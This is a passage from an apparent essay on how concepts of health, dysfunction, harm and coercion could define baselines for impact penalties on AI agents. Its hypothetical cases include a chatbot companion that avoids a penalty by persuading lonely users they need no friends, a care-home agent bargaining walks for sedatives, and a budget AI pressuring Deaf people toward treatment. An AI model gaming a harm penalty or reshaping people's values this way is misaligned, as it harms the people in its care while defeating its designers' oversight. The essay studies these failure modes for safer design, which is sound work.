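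Doctors chose the young group because a high risk of fracture is normal in old age, so a range adjusted for age would fail to identify the patients who need help. Some were uneasy about this choice, since it implies that nearly every woman will develop osteoporosis if she lives long enough.

Since 2007, the World Health Organization has also compared the bone density of men over fifty with that of white women aged 20 to 29 in an American survey. The scan measures mineral per unit of area, which makes larger bones look denser, so men start with higher readings. At the same reading, men and women have about the same risk of fracture. If doctors compared men with men, they would diagnose osteoporosis in men at a lower risk of fracture than in women, which many doctors thought unreasonable.

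The 1994 report also considered basing the limit on people who had already broken bones, by drawing the line two standard deviations *above* their average density. It didn't adopt this definition, but British guidelines later used a similar idea to decide whom to treat. They offered treatment to anyone whose fracture risk reached that of a woman of the same age who had already had such a fracture. The threshold was a ten-year risk of 7 per cent at fifty and 34 per cent at ninety, until a revision capped it at 20 per cent from the age of seventy. An American guideline uses 20 per cent at every age, partly because of cost.

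Naturalists could reply, as Boorse suggests, that old age may not be a proper stage of human life, which would make young adults the natural standard for everyone older. Boorse recognizes that this would make the menopause a disease. It also would not explain why doctors compare men with women. Naturalists could also reply that osteoporosis is a risk factor and not a disease. *Boundaries of Disease* reports that Peter Schwartz concluded this about osteoporosis, high blood pressure and several other conditions, because they fail the test of dysfunction. Boorse also distinguishes *theoretical* health, the absence of disease, from *practical* health, roughly the absence of treatable illness, and naturalists could say that the T-score concerns practical health.

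Binney answers that a bone that breaks easily is functioning less well, and that doctors look for both hidden dysfunction and risk to prevent symptoms and suffering. This seems a strong case against Boorse's claim about how doctors choose their comparison groups. But it shows only that doctors set aside a factual concept of disease when it doesn't help them predict fractures, not that such a concept is impossible.

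Doctors adjust the groups for children too. Binney (2024), in *Reference-Class Problems Are Real*, describes how they account for puberty, skeletal maturity, body size and muscle mass as well as age and sex, guided by what they already know about health and disease. These adjustments are useful because a small child's bones look less dense on a scan even when they are healthy. In a harm baseline, though, they could hide an injury. If an agent planned a child's meals so badly that she stopped growing, her bones would look normal in a comparison with other small children.

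### Where dysfunction begins

Whichever comparison group the designer picks, normal functioning needs a lower limit. Schwartz (2007), in *Defining Dysfunction*, calls explaining where that limit lies the *line-drawing problem* and illustrates it with Mr Smith, who is seventy. The average heart pumps out about 60 per cent of the blood in its main chamber with each beat. After a heart attack, Mr Smith's figure was around 50 per cent, which is still normal. A few years later it fell to 20 per cent, fluid leaked into his lungs and he became short of breath. His heart became dysfunctional at some point between 50 and 20 per cent, but it is hard to say what determines that point.

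Boorse calls the lower limit of normal arbitrary, but Schwartz takes him to mean that it must still fall in the low tail of the distribution, perhaps around two standard deviations below the mean. Schwartz reasons that it would be a mistake to diagnose dwarfism in a child who is taller than 60 per cent of other children, however much the parents want a taller child.

A small movement within that tail can have large effects. Suppose an agent's product lowers everyone's lung function by 10 points, starting from the usual mean of 100 and standard deviation of 10. Per 1,000 people, the causal version gives:

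| Lower limit | Score at the limit | Below the limit already | Counted as harmed | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth percentile | 84 | 50 | 260 | 1,360 |
| 2.5th percentile | 80 | 25 | 170 | 800 |
| First percentile | 77 | 10 | 90 | 400 |

All 1,000 people have lost 10 points, so the real loss is 10,000 points. Moving the limit from the fifth to the first percentile removes about 170 of them from the count of people harmed and cuts the penalty by 70 per cent. Someone who falls from 90 to 80 counts as harmed by about 4 points under the higher limit and not at all under the lower one. The exact position of the limit matters here because many people end up near it when an agent does a little damage to a large population, even if Boorse is right that it rarely matters in diagnosis.

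A limit based on frequency alone would count common diseases as normal and the weakest hearts in a healthy population as dysfunctional, so Schwartz proposes to consider consequences as well. In one thought experiment, two areas of the brain help to coordinate movement, and both lose cells with age. Among men of seventy, the weakest 30 per cent in the first area have symptoms of moderate Parkinson's disease, while in the second only the weakest 2 per cent do. Doctors would surely set the limit at 30 per cent for the first area and 2 per cent for the second. The limit should therefore be higher where low functioning has worse consequences.

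For Schwartz, the consequences that matter are significant reductions in an ability the species has typically had for a very long time, such as seeing or running. A heart's pumping figure of 50 per cent therefore does not become a dysfunction because a vain man minds it. Blindness is a dysfunction even in a society so supportive that blind people live as long as others. The facts settle which kinds of consequence count, but not how large a reduction must be to be significant, and Schwartz accepts that some arbitrariness will always remain.

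In *The Quantitative Problem for Theories of Dysfunction and Disease*, Schramme (2021) tries to remove more of it by looking at what the rest of the body needs. A part is dysfunctional if it fails to produce the effect that the rest of the body depends on. Statistics can help us discover how much of that effect is needed, but they do not set the amount. For example, a resting adult's heart has to pump about 5 litres a minute, and a heart that can't is dysfunctional however many others are equally weak. A harmful product that weakened everybody's lungs would not lower this kind of limit.

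But the body needs different amounts of lung function for different activities, so each activity gives a different lower limit. If sitting required a lung score of 40, climbing stairs 70 and running 90, the person who fell from 90 to 80 would be harmed only by the standard for running. Schramme recognizes that the level each part needs is a matter of fact only once we have settled how well the whole system should perform, and says that this choice depends on the researcher's interests. Theories that define health by a person's abilities face a similar question. Hundertmark (2026), in *What Health Is*, asks which abilities complete health requires and to what degree, and answers that it requires the abilities, and the degree of each, that the organism would have in its design state, which the history of its traits determines.

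Schramme also allows doctors to set the lower limit of normal below the one biologists use. Any short-sightedness might be a biological dysfunction, since the image on the retina isn't sharp, but doctors could reasonably ignore mild cases that bother nobody. Doctors may then call only biological dysfunctions diseases, and which ones they include depends on human interests.

### Healthier, without a line

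Perhaps we don't need a lower limit of normal. Schroeder (2013), in *Rethinking health*, suggests that "healthier than" may be more basic than "healthy", just as "taller than" is more basic than "tall". On a version of this idea built from Boorse's theory, one person is healthier than another in some respect if the relevant part serves survival and reproduction better. Calling someone healthy then means only that they are healthier than enough of the people in some comparison group.

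Schroeder's main example compares two women. Alys, a successful farmer in the early Middle Ages, ate meat and dairy products and got more iron than her neighbours, so she had more energy. Allie, a factory worker today, gets more iron than Alys did but less than her co-workers, and she tires easily. It seems right to say that Alys was healthy, that Allie is unhealthy and that Allie is healthier than Alys. These judgements are consistent if "healthy" is relative to a comparison group rather than the name of a single fixed state. In the same way, we can say that Usain Bolt is fast and that a slow train is faster than he is.

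Common damage is no longer a puzzle on this view. If pollution weakens everyone's lungs, everyone is less healthy than they would have been, whatever label we give them. The main drawback is that talent becomes a form of health. An Olympic champion would be healthier, in at least one respect, than the athletes who came second and third. Boorse denies this, but Schroeder is willing to accept it.

Dropping the line L from an impact penalty turns the causal version into the plain counterfactual loss, and normal functioning no longer determines which losses count. The remaining measure of how well a part works is still useful because it would detect the damage to the old woman's bones and the 10 points that each of the 1,000 people lost.

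Comparing the sizes of health losses requires more than a ranking. Knowing that a level of 80 is less healthy than 90 doesn't tell an agent whether a fall from 90 to 80 is worse than a fall from 60 to 55. A pure ranking would support only a rule such as "never leave anyone less healthy than they would have been in any respect", which would forbid surgery. Schroeder also limits the proposal to comparisons in one respect at a time, and doubts that we can say whether someone with a broken leg is healthier than someone with pneumonia. Hausman's probabilities of achieving a bodily goal could provide numbers for a single organ, but not a total for the whole person.

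A designer who wanted to protect weaker people without a line could penalize the *share* of function lost:

penalty = max(0, f* − f) ÷ f*

The penalty for falling from 120 to 100 is then about 17 per cent, from 90 to 80 about 11 per cent, and from 60 to 55 about 8 per cent. Each lost point is penalised twice as heavily at 60 as at 120, with no sudden change at 84. If death counts as 0, the penalty for killing anyone is 100 per cent, so this formula also avoids giving a smaller penalty for killing someone who is sick. But it requires a scale with a true zero, and there is no biological reason to prefer this curve to a steeper or flatter one.

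### A choice that facts leave open

Kingma leaves Boorse with the modest claim that facts alone determine who is healthy once somebody has chosen the reference classes. Boorse can answer with an argument adapted from his reply to a different objection. Choosing to build a house of wood instead of concrete reflects the builder's values but doesn't make "wood" and "concrete" evaluative concepts. Kingma accepts the analogy but thinks it misses the difficulty, because people turn to a theory of health to settle contested cases, and in those cases the choice of classes may decide the answer.

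Kingma's later paper, *Naturalism about Health and Disease* (2014), separates four things that naturalists and normativists can disagree about: the ordinary use of the concepts of health and disease, refined versions of those concepts, how to measure dysfunction, and what justifies measuring it that way. A designer who picks a comparison group and a lower limit of normal is choosing how to measure dysfunction and needs to justify that choice.

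Even if the facts don't settle which comparison groups to use, the justification for choosing them need not involve values. In *Health as a Secondary Property*, Broadbent agrees with Kingma that there is no objective reason to use Boorse's groups, and asks why we should not also divide people by postcode or favourite colour. He still denies that disease is a value-laden concept. Some choices without a factual basis are harmless, such as whether to measure temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

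The choices in a harm penalty, by contrast, can do harm because they determine whose injuries the agent may ignore. A designer who moves the lung limit from 84 to 77 needs a moral or practical reason for not counting the losses of those 170 people in every 1,000. Because designers have to make such choices, biology cannot supply a complete, value-free baseline. The baseline is still partly factual, since the rest of the calculation is a matter of fact. People who disagree about the comparison group can at least check how many fractures each choice would have missed.

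## Accounts of health that rest on values

Normativists put values into the definition of health itself, rather than letting them enter through the choice of a comparison group or a lower limit. Each of their accounts suggests a baseline on which an agent harms people if it leaves them worse off in ways that matter to them or their society, sometimes even when all their organs work normally.

### Dysfunction without harm

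Jerome Wakefield's account lies between naturalism and normativism. Like Boorse, Wakefield holds that every disorder involves a dysfunction, the failure of some internal mechanism to perform its natural function. But Wakefield adds that the dysfunction must harm the person. In his original definition, harm is "judged by the standards of the person's culture" (quoted in Fagerberg 2023, *What We Argue about when We Argue about Disease*). This baseline would penalize an agent only for causing dysfunctions that are harmful by those standards.

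Wakefield (2014), in *The Biostatistical Theory Versus the Harmful Dysfunction Analysis, Part 1*, defends the harm requirement with cases of dysfunction that medicine supposedly does not class as disorders. The best known is Mary Mallon, or "Typhoid Mary", a New York cook who apparently never had symptoms but infected many people with typhoid fever, several of whom died. Typhoid bacteria were multiplying inside her, which Wakefield considers an obvious dysfunction, yet newspapers called her a healthy carrier. The World Health Organization's disease classification, ICD-10, lists typhoid carriers in a chapter on factors that influence health, not under typhoid fever. HIV infection without symptoms is in the same chapter. Wakefield concludes that a disorder must harm the person who has it, since the deaths Mallon caused did not make her own condition a disorder.

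In the 2024 reply, Boorse points out that this chapter of ICD-10 also lists missing limbs, so it is no guide to who is healthy. Mary could have had a disease other than typhoid fever, depending on where the bacteria lived. Perhaps nothing in her body was malfunctioning if they grew on a gallstone and damaged no cells, but something was if they grew inside immune cells that should have destroyed them. Her death certificate listed her 24 years as a carrier as a contributing cause of death, so the infection may have harmed her. Boorse also cites a 1998 decision in which the US Supreme Court held that HIV infection is a disorder from the beginning, because the virus attacks the immune system at once.

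Wakefield and Boorse also disagree about whether anything has failed in a body whose organs are all on the opposite side from usual. The pathologist Matthew Baillie described such a case in 1788 and thought the arrangement could not have affected the man's health. Wakefield infers that some mechanism in the embryo must have failed, and researchers have since traced the reversal to the motion of certain cilia, tiny hairs on the embryo's cells. Boorse sees no dysfunction in a reversal that leaves survival and reproduction unaffected, so in his view the cilia have not failed. The case is little help in deciding whether disorders have to be harmful, because Wakefield and Boorse each base their verdict on their own theory of functions.

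Boorse has better evidence from five skin conditions, including common warts and cherry angiomas, which are small red spots made of widened blood vessels. Medical reference books describe all five as harmless, and ICD-10 lists them in its chapters on diseases, so medicine seems to recognize harmless diseases. Wakefield's remaining example is harmless genetic mutations. Everyone carries 100 to 200 new ones, and Boorse leaves this example for another paper.

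Designers have more reason to care about which conditions a penalty leaves out than about which ones medicine calls disorders. Leaving out warts would do little damage. But if an agent infected someone with HIV, a penalty based on symptoms could stay at zero for years. It would also leave out the harm Mary Mallon suffered from being a carrier, since health officials confined her twice, the second time permanently.

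### A circle in the definition

If a designer defines harming someone as giving them a disorder, and uses Wakefield's definition of a disorder, the definitions are circular. To determine whether an infection harms the patient, the agent must determine whether it is a disorder, which requires already knowing whether it is harmful. Boorse's theory avoids this circularity because his definition of pathology doesn't include harm.

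Wakefield set out to explain disorder, not harm, so this is no objection to him. But anyone using his account as a baseline for harm would first need a separate account of harm, which they could then apply directly. Adding the dysfunction requirement would only narrow the penalty to harms that involve some malfunction of body or mind.

The separate account is hard to find. Kukla (2022) remarks that philosophers have struggled to say what sort of badness is essential to disease. The obvious candidate is the counterfactual comparative account, but *The harm of medical disorder as harm in the damage sense* (Limbaugh 2019) shows that it brings back the problem of preemption. In atrial fibrillation, the upper chambers of the heart lose their normal rhythm, and blood can pool there and form clots. Once clots have formed, the weak beat may be all that keeps them in the heart. A normal beat would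 push them into the artery to the lungs, with worse effects. The patient would then be worse off without the fibrillation, so the account implies that the fibrillation stopped being a disorder when the clots formed.

If an agent had caused the fibrillation, its penalty would disappear just as the patient's condition became more dangerous. This happens only if the comparison starts after the clots have formed, as it would under a stepwise baseline. If the agent had done nothing from the start, no clots would have formed and the patient would clearly be better off.

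Limbaugh's own solution is to call a dysfunction harmful in the sense that poison is harmful even in a sealed bottle. A dysfunction is harmful in this sense if it causes something bad in itself, such as pain, or if it disposes the person to suffer in circumstances where others would not. Someone who lacks an enzyme and would be in pain after eating certain foods is damaged even if they never eat them. This avoids the circularity, because we can recognize pain without a concept of disorder. It would also count an HIV infection as harmful from the first day. But the account still needs a reference class to specify who the "others" are. An adult who cannot digest milk is damaged compared with most northern Europeans, but not compared with most adults in the East Asian population that Griffiths and Matthewson describe.

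Wakefield has since moved in a similar direction. In *Harm as a necessary component of the concept of medical disorder*, Wakefield and Conrad judge a dysfunction by its typical effects in standard circumstances, and use social values to decide which effects are harmful. In an online discussion of the paper, the philosopher Stephen Kershnar objected that this sets a very low bar for disorder if a disposition to mild harm is enough and each culture decides what counts as harm. A low bar matters less for a penalty than for a diagnosis, since a mild harm can carry a small penalty. Letting the culture decide is a more serious problem for a designer, because a culture can be wrong about who has been harmed.

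### Goals, luck and importance

The Swedish philosopher Lennart Nordenfelt starts from the whole person instead of the organs. In his account, people are healthy if they are able, in accepted circumstances, to reach their *vital goals*, the goals they must reach to be at least minimally happy. According to Hundertmark, Nordenfelt's list of these goals for humans includes food, a sheltered home, some economic security, and some pleasures of the intellect and of movement.

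To turn this into a baseline, let gᵢ be how reliably a person can reach vital goal i after the agent has acted, and gᵢ* how reliably they could have reached it if the agent had left them alone. Let tᵢ be the reliability that minimal happiness requires. Then:

harm = sum over vital goals i of max(0, min(tᵢ, gᵢ*) − gᵢ)

This is the causal version of the normal-function baseline with goals in place of organs. It also resembles attainable utility, except that it measures how well the person, rather than the agent, could pursue various goals. It gives the right answer about an adult who asks to be sterilized, because someone who wants no children loses no vital goal. But it gives the same answer if a surgical robot secretly sterilizes that adult, even though the adult never agreed to the operation and might have come to want children later.

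A penalty based on Nordenfelt's account would miss some harms because of two details. The first is that health depends on *second-order* abilities, which are abilities to acquire an ability through training. This explains why an Argentinian who has never learned Mandarin is not unhealthy. But Hundertmark objects that people with minor fractures can also regain their abilities, through rest and exercise, so the account implies that their health is unimpaired. A robot that broke someone's leg would then receive no penalty as long as the leg could heal. The second is that Nordenfelt assesses health in "accepted circumstances", so that it does not depend on where a person happens to be. Society decides which circumstances are acceptable. An agent that made someone's actual surroundings worse would therefore not change their health in this sense.

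*Disease* (Cooper, 2002) counts a condition as a disease if it is bad for the person to have, the person is unlucky to have it, and it is potentially medically treatable. The same condition can therefore be a disease in one person and not in another, just as a daisy can be a weed in one garden and a flower in the next. The treatability requirement separates disease from misfortunes such as debt, but it would be absurd in a penalty for harm. Death can't be treated, so an AI agent would be penalized for injuring a patient but not for killing one.

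A designer would drop that requirement and compare how well off people are with how well off they could reasonably have hoped to be. Cooper counts people as unlucky, roughly, if they are worse off than most people of the same sex and age, which brings back Boorse's comparison groups. But Cooper also counts people as unlucky if everyone shares their condition and everyone could realistically be free of it, as with tooth decay. A penalty based on this account would therefore apply if a product damaged everybody's lungs, although someone would have to judge what is realistic.

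Hundertmark's account combines biology with what matters to the person. In the *theoretical* sense, people are completely healthy if they have all the abilities of their design state, so someone who is deaf or has chosen to be sterilized is not. In the *practical* sense, they need only have the ones that are important to them. A baseline of practical health would penalize an agent for taking away an ability only if the ability is part of the person's biological design and matters to them.

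These three accounts, used as baselines, give different verdicts on the same acts:

| What the agent does | Wakefield in 2014 | Nordenfelt | Hundertmark's practical health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infects someone with a virus that never causes symptoms | no harm | no harm | harm if an important ability becomes less reliable |
| Breaks a leg that will heal | harm | no harm | harm |
| Secretly sterilizes someone who wants no children | depends on the culture | no harm | no harm |
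| Removes the ramp a wheelchair user needs | no harm | no harm | no harm |

None of these accounts counts the removal of the ramp, because it doesn't change the wheelchair user's body or general abilities. Many disabled people would say that disability comes about through exactly this kind of change to their surroundings.

### Deafness as damage

In 1976 the Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation, a British activist group, wrote that "it is society which disables physically impaired people". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability* quotes this as a statement of the *social model*, in which disability is the way buildings, jobs and institutions exclude people with certain bodies. In the rival medical model, the disadvantage comes mainly from the body's failure to function.

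The philosopher Ron Amundson criticized the idea of normal function itself. In a passage from 2000, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that dividing human variation into normal and abnormal is no better founded than dividing it into races. "Diversity of function is a fact of biology," he writes, and the line between normal and abnormal reflects social norms.

The analogy with race applies well to the lower limit of normal. Skin colour varies by degrees and people decide where to divide it, just as somebody decides that a lung score of 84 is normal and 83 is not. The analogy is a weaker objection to Hausman's comparisons of efficiency, which need no dividing line. An ear that detects no sound works less well as an ear than one that does, whatever the social norms. But the person with the deaf ear is not necessarily worse off, and a baseline that uses functioning in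 place of well-being assumes that they are.

This assumption could lead an agent to act against the wishes of Deaf people. Many people who were born deaf and use a sign language call themselves Deaf, with a capital letter, and regard themselves as members of a community with its own language. Suppose a city puts an AI system in charge of part of its health budget and penalizes it, under the shortfall version, for every resident whose hearing is below normal. The system can reduce this penalty by restoring hearing, but not by paying for interpreters or captions, which do not change anyone's hearing. So even if nobody programmed it to be hostile to Deaf people, it has an incentive to move money from interpreters to treatment, to keep pressing people who have already refused treatment, and to discourage Deaf couples from having children who might be deaf.

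The causal version removes the incentive to treat people who don't want treatment, but it would not penalize the system for dismissing the interpreters. The social model suggests a baseline that measures what people can take part in, given their actual surroundings, so removing a ramp or an interpreter would count as a loss.

The social model has its own difficulty with an agent that deafens a hearing person. In a town where everyone signs and nothing depends on hearing, the victim could take part in everything after learning to sign, and a penalty based only on participation would then be close to zero. Yet the victim has lost music and the voices of their family without agreeing to it. A defender of the social model can reply that forcing such a change on someone is wrong even if a Deaf life is as good as a hearing one, and that relearning how to live is itself a heavy burden. The penalty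 must then depend on consent and on the burden of the change, as well as on how the person fares before and after.

### Health as whatever medicine ought to manage

In 2014 Quill Kukla proposed a definition of health that leaves out biology. Veit (2025), in *Why the concepts of health and disease cannot be grounded in social justice alone*, quotes the proposal in full. Kukla counts something as a health condition exactly when medicalizing it would do the most for people's collective well-being, given the resources they have. Medicalizing a condition means giving doctors and medical institutions a large part in understanding and managing it. Health is then a relative absence of such conditions.

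The corresponding baseline would penalize an agent for leaving people with conditions that medicine ought to manage. It has some attractive results. Homosexuality is not a health condition, whatever its effect on reproduction, because medicalizing it makes people's lives worse. Poor nutrition among children in low-income families may count as one, even before any organ has failed. Mary Mallon's infection presumably counts too, because managing it protected the people she cooked for.

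Veit argues that any purely normative definition of this kind is self-defeating, partly because Kukla leaves "social justice" open, so consequentialists, libertarians and others can all use the definition. Veit imagines a society whose strict religious majority classes opposition to its religion as a mental disorder and justifies this by appealing to collective well-being. Kukla's definition was meant to prevent such abuses, but this society could use it to defend them.

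Kukla could answer that the majority is mistaken. The definition refers to what *would* be best for collective well-being, not to what most people think is best. This reply seems fair, but it does not help a designer much. An agent has no access to the correct theory of justice, so it would have to work from somebody's estimate, which in Veit's example would be the majority's.

Veit's other reason concerns the tools of medicine, which doctors developed to deal with diseases. If a health condition is anything that these tools could usefully address, researchers will develop tools for a wider range of problems, and those problems will become health conditions too. Unless something outside the definition limits this process, every injustice will eventually become a health condition, and "health" will mean the same as "justice". Naturalist or social facts could supply a limit, but then the definition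 would not be purely normative.

An AI system could speed this process up. If it found a cheap way to relieve loneliness through clinics, loneliness might become a health condition, and the system's baseline would expand to include it. That might be welcome, but the scope of the penalty would then depend on what the system had learned to do. Veit suggests that people who care about well-being and autonomy should appeal to them directly. Disease matters morally because it usually reduces both, and that link can be supported by evidence instead of being built into the definition of disease.

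### Runaways, low expectations and persuasion

Before the American Civil War, some physicians in the South classed the tendency of enslaved people to run away as a disease, which they called drapetomania. This is the standard example of what can go wrong if a society's values decide who is sick. Wakefield's account does not count this tendency as a disease, because nothing has malfunctioned in a person who wants to escape from slavery. Boorse acknowledges this advantage in a passage that Wakefield quotes, where he writes that requiring a dysfunction gives nearly all the benefits of his own theory in preventing political abuse of medical language.

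However, the dysfunction requirement protects people only from invented disorders. Suppose an agent that worked for slaveholders lamed a man so that he could not run. His leg is clearly dysfunctional, but by the standards of a slaveholding society this might not be a harm to him, and then the agent would receive no penalty. Cooper's account does better, because its test is whether the condition is bad for the man himself. On Nordenfelt's account the man's vital goals are his own, but his society still decides which circumstances are acceptable, and this society accepts slavery.

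Asking what is bad for each person can miss harms to people who have learned to expect little. Suppose an AI agent that manages a care home stops taking the residents outside. At first the residents name going out as one of five things they need to be minimally happy. Two years later they name only the other four, and by that list they have lost nothing. Hundertmark raises the same problem for the philosopher Bill Fulford, who ties health to the actions people ordinarily perform without thinking. If a person with a bad back gets used to avoiding certain movements, those movements are no longer ordinary actions for that person, and Fulford's account seems to imply that the person has recovered.

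For the care home, the designer could use the list the residents would have had if the agent had done nothing. This doesn't work for people whose expectations were low before the agent arrived. A fixed list of human needs would cover them, but somebody would have to decide what goes on it. Cooper sees problems with both approaches. People can lack crucial information, like the members of a South American tribe who valued the coloured spots caused by a skin disease without knowing that it could kill them. Ideal standards of human flourishing avoid such mistakes, but it is unclear how anyone would discover them.

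A fixed list also risks repeating the mistake about deafness, since anyone can dismiss a Deaf person's satisfaction with life as mere adaptation. Trusting only people who have experienced both conditions would exclude everyone born deaf. It would include an artist Cooper mentions, who lost his colour vision after a head injury, came to prize the way he now saw, and years later turned down a possible treatment. A better rule might be to accept people's satisfaction with a condition if they are well informed and could realistically change it. This would cover Deaf people who decline an available treatment, but not residents whom nobody will take outside. It doesn't settle cases where no treatment exists.

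An agent may also be able to change the values themselves. For example, a chatbot companion's users might gradually become worse at talking to other people. If friendship is one of their vital goals, this counts as harm. The chatbot could avoid the penalty by helping them practise, or by persuading them that they don't need friends. Persuasion might be easier, and it would keep them talking to the chatbot.

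The rule that a comparison group must not depend on anything the agent can influence also applies to values. The designer could record what people cared about before they met the agent, or estimate what they would care about without it. Either method would remove the agent's incentive to persuade people to change their values, but would also discount changes that people have good reason to welcome. A woman who is losing her hearing might learn to sign from an AI tutor, make Deaf friends and stop wanting treatment, and a penalty based on her old values would still treat her hearing as something she badly needs.

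Once an agent talks to much of the population, Wakefield's social standard is more vulnerable to its influence than a personal one, because it is even harder to estimate what a whole culture would have valued without the agent. Hundertmark's design state is less vulnerable because it depends mostly on the history of selection. But Hundertmark allows learning during a person's life to shape parts of the design state, such as how the brain is organized for language, so an agent that taught young children might slightly influence it.

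### What a hybrid would keep

Hundertmark's two senses of health suggest a way to combine the accounts. The theoretical sense identifies what a person has lost, and the practical sense determines how much the loss matters. Boorse would allow something similar, since he says others can add evaluative criteria to his factual concept "to taste". Veit doubts that people will agree on any hybrid, because they give different weights to scientific and moral aims and have no common standard for judging the result. This is a good objection to offering a hybrid as *the* definition of health, but a designer only needs a penalty whose weights people can see and dispute.

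The causal version of the normal-function baseline can be adapted in this way. For each ability i, let fᵢ be its level after the agent has acted, fᵢ* its level if the agent had done nothing, and Lᵢ the lower limit of normal. Let vᵢ be the weight that the ability has for this person. Then:

penalty = sum over abilities i of vᵢ × max(0, min(Lᵢ, fᵢ*) − fᵢ)

If every vᵢ is 1, values affect the penalty only through the choice of abilities, limits and scales. It is difficult to decide when to lower a weight. If vᵢ falls to 0 whenever a person has no use for an ability, the agent again receives no penalty for secret sterilization. It would be safer to lower the weight only when the person has agreed to the particular loss, and to leave it at 1 for infants, unconscious patients and anyone else who cannot be asked. The agent should have no part in setting the weights. If the agent's own damage cannot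 move the limit, as when the limit is taken from the comparison world, the formula would count the lamed man's leg, and also the HIV infection if it measures immune function. It would not penalize an agent for helping someone escape from slavery or for leaving Deaf people alone.

The formula still misses harms that involve no loss of function. Suppose a pharmacy robot gives a woman dummy pills in place of her contraceptives and she becomes pregnant. Pregnancy is not a disease, and her body is functioning normally. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, women typically use contraception for the sake of autonomy and control over their lives, not to treat an illness. No choice of weights can fix this, because a weight only multiplies a loss of function identified in the factual part, and here there is none. To count what the robot did as harm, the designer would have to compare it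 with what a pharmacy owes its customers.

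## Baselines drawn from norms and expectations

The pharmacy robot's dummy pills left all of the customer's organs working normally, but no pharmacy should hand out such pills and no customer expects to get them. A baseline for conduct would compare the robot's action with what is normal for someone in its position, so the dummy pills would count against the robot whether or not the customer lost any function. However, "normal" is as ambiguous for conduct as it is for bodies.

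### Threats and the expected course of events

Robert Nozick faced this ambiguity in a 1969 essay on coercion. A threat proposes to make people worse off if they refuse, and an offer does not, so telling them apart requires a baseline for "worse off". Nozick used the "normal or natural or expected course of events", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*. His test compares this baseline with the half of the proposal that the recipient likes less. For a robber's victim, that half is "if you keep your money, I will hurt you". People who keep their money normally come to no harm, so the robber is making a threat. For a travel agent's customer, it is "if you don't pay, you get no holiday". People don't normally get free holidays, so the travel agent is making an offer.

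"Expected" can mean what people predict or what morality requires. Nozick imagines an owner who beats a slave every day and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with the beating the slave would predict, but a threat compared with the absence of beatings that morality requires, and it seems right to call it a threat. In another of Nozick's cases, a dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 demands an unpleasant task as well. If the dealer morally ought to sell nothing, the moral baseline makes this an offer, yet it seems to be a threat. Nozick proposes using whichever baseline the recipient prefers when the two disagree, which is the moral one for the slave and the predicted one for the addict.

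The same question arises for the agent that stopped taking care-home residents outside. Suppose that two years later it proposes to take a resident for a walk if she accepts a sedative. By then she expects to stay indoors, so the proposal is an offer when judged against her expectations, but it is a threat to keep her indoors when judged against what a care home owes its residents.

The philosopher Michael Gorr proposed letting preferences decide every case, not only those where the baselines disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that, under this proposal, an electricity company would be coercing customers when it cuts them off for not paying, because most people would prefer free electricity. Alan Wertheimer uses only a moral baseline, so he counts a proposal as a threat if it would leave people worse off than they ought to be.

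*Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman, 1981) argues that a moral baseline would make the concept of coercion much less useful. Socialists and defenders of free markets argue about whether low wage offers are coercive because both sides think coercion would count against free markets. If we first had to decide whether free markets were just, we would learn nothing more by finding out that they were coercive. Wakefield's definition of disorder has a similar problem when a designer uses it to define harm.

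Zimmerman also rejects comparison with what the other party usually does, since a shopkeeper who merely raised a price would then be making a coercive threat. Zimmerman prefers a counterfactual baseline that makes no moral assumptions: how the person would have fared without the other party's interference. If an employer offers a destitute person on an island a job at starvation wages, the offer is coercive if the employer has been preventing anyone from building a boat to leave. A care robot that locks the doors and then bargains over opening them would also count as coercive. But this baseline seems to miss a robot that bargains over walks with residents who can't go out without help, because failing to help them is not interference. Inaction baselines also miss this kind of neglect.

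### Norms in judgements of cause

People also rely on norms when they decide what caused an outcome. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) discusses a homeowner who goes away in hot weather and a neighbour who promises to water the flowers but doesn't. The flowers die. They would have survived if the neighbour or anybody else had watered them. A purely counterfactual test therefore treats the neighbour and everybody else alike, although we might blame only the neighbour, who had promised to water them.

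Halpern and Hitchcock add a ranking of situations by how normal they are. To test whether something was a cause, we imagine a situation without it in which the outcome does not occur. It counts as a cause only if that imagined situation is at least as normal as the actual one. If several things pass, the best cause is the one whose imagined situation is most normal. The flowers have a simple causal model:

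D = H × (1 − W)

D is 1 if the flowers die, H is 1 if the weather is hot, and W is 1 if the neighbour waters the flowers. In reality H is 1 and W is 0, so D is 1. To test whether the neighbour's failure to water the flowers caused their death, we set W to 1, and the flowers live. If the neighbour had promised to water them, the situation where W is 1 is at least as normal as the actual one, so the failure was a cause. If the neighbour had no reason to water them, we may rank that situation as less normal than the actual one, and then the failure was not a cause.

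Philosophers who deny that omissions are ever causes can be understood as treating inaction as more normal than action in every case. An inaction baseline does much the same for an AI agent, because an agent that does nothing while the flowers die has not departed from the baseline. Halpern and Hitchcock also mention views on which the default is a system's state at some starting time, or the way the system would develop undisturbed. These resemble the starting-state and initial inaction baselines. A designer who picks one of the usual baselines therefore takes a position on what is normal. Inaction is again hard to define, since holding one's breath could count as an action or merely as the absence of breathing.

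*Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) describes an experiment on how rules affect judgements about what caused a problem. A receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are not, but both regularly do. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pens left. Participants rated how much they agreed that each person had caused the problem, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.2 for the professor and 2.8 for the assistant. Both groups usually took pens, so the rule seems to explain the difference better than how often each group took them.

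In a replication that Halpern and Hitchcock report, the average responsibility ratings were 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant. When the story allowed professors to take pens too, the averages were 3.0 for the professor and 3.53 for the assistant. People therefore held the assistant more responsible even though only the rule for professors had changed.

Hitchcock and Knobe think such judgements are useful because they direct attention to what we should change. A student who failed a test would have avoided failing if a lion had eaten the teacher, but it is more useful for the student to think about drinking less the night before. This purpose fits a penalty well, because a designer wants to know which of an agent's actions to change.

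### When the norms disagree

In *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011), Halpern and Hitchcock list several kinds of norm that affect judgements of cause: statistical norms, moral norms, the policies of institutions, and norms of proper functioning, which say how hearts and spark plugs should work. Hitchcock and Knobe found that norms of proper functioning had this effect in a story about a machine that short-circuits when two wires touch the battery at once. Only the black wire is supposed to touch it, and people were more inclined to call the red wire the cause, as they were with the professor in the pen story.

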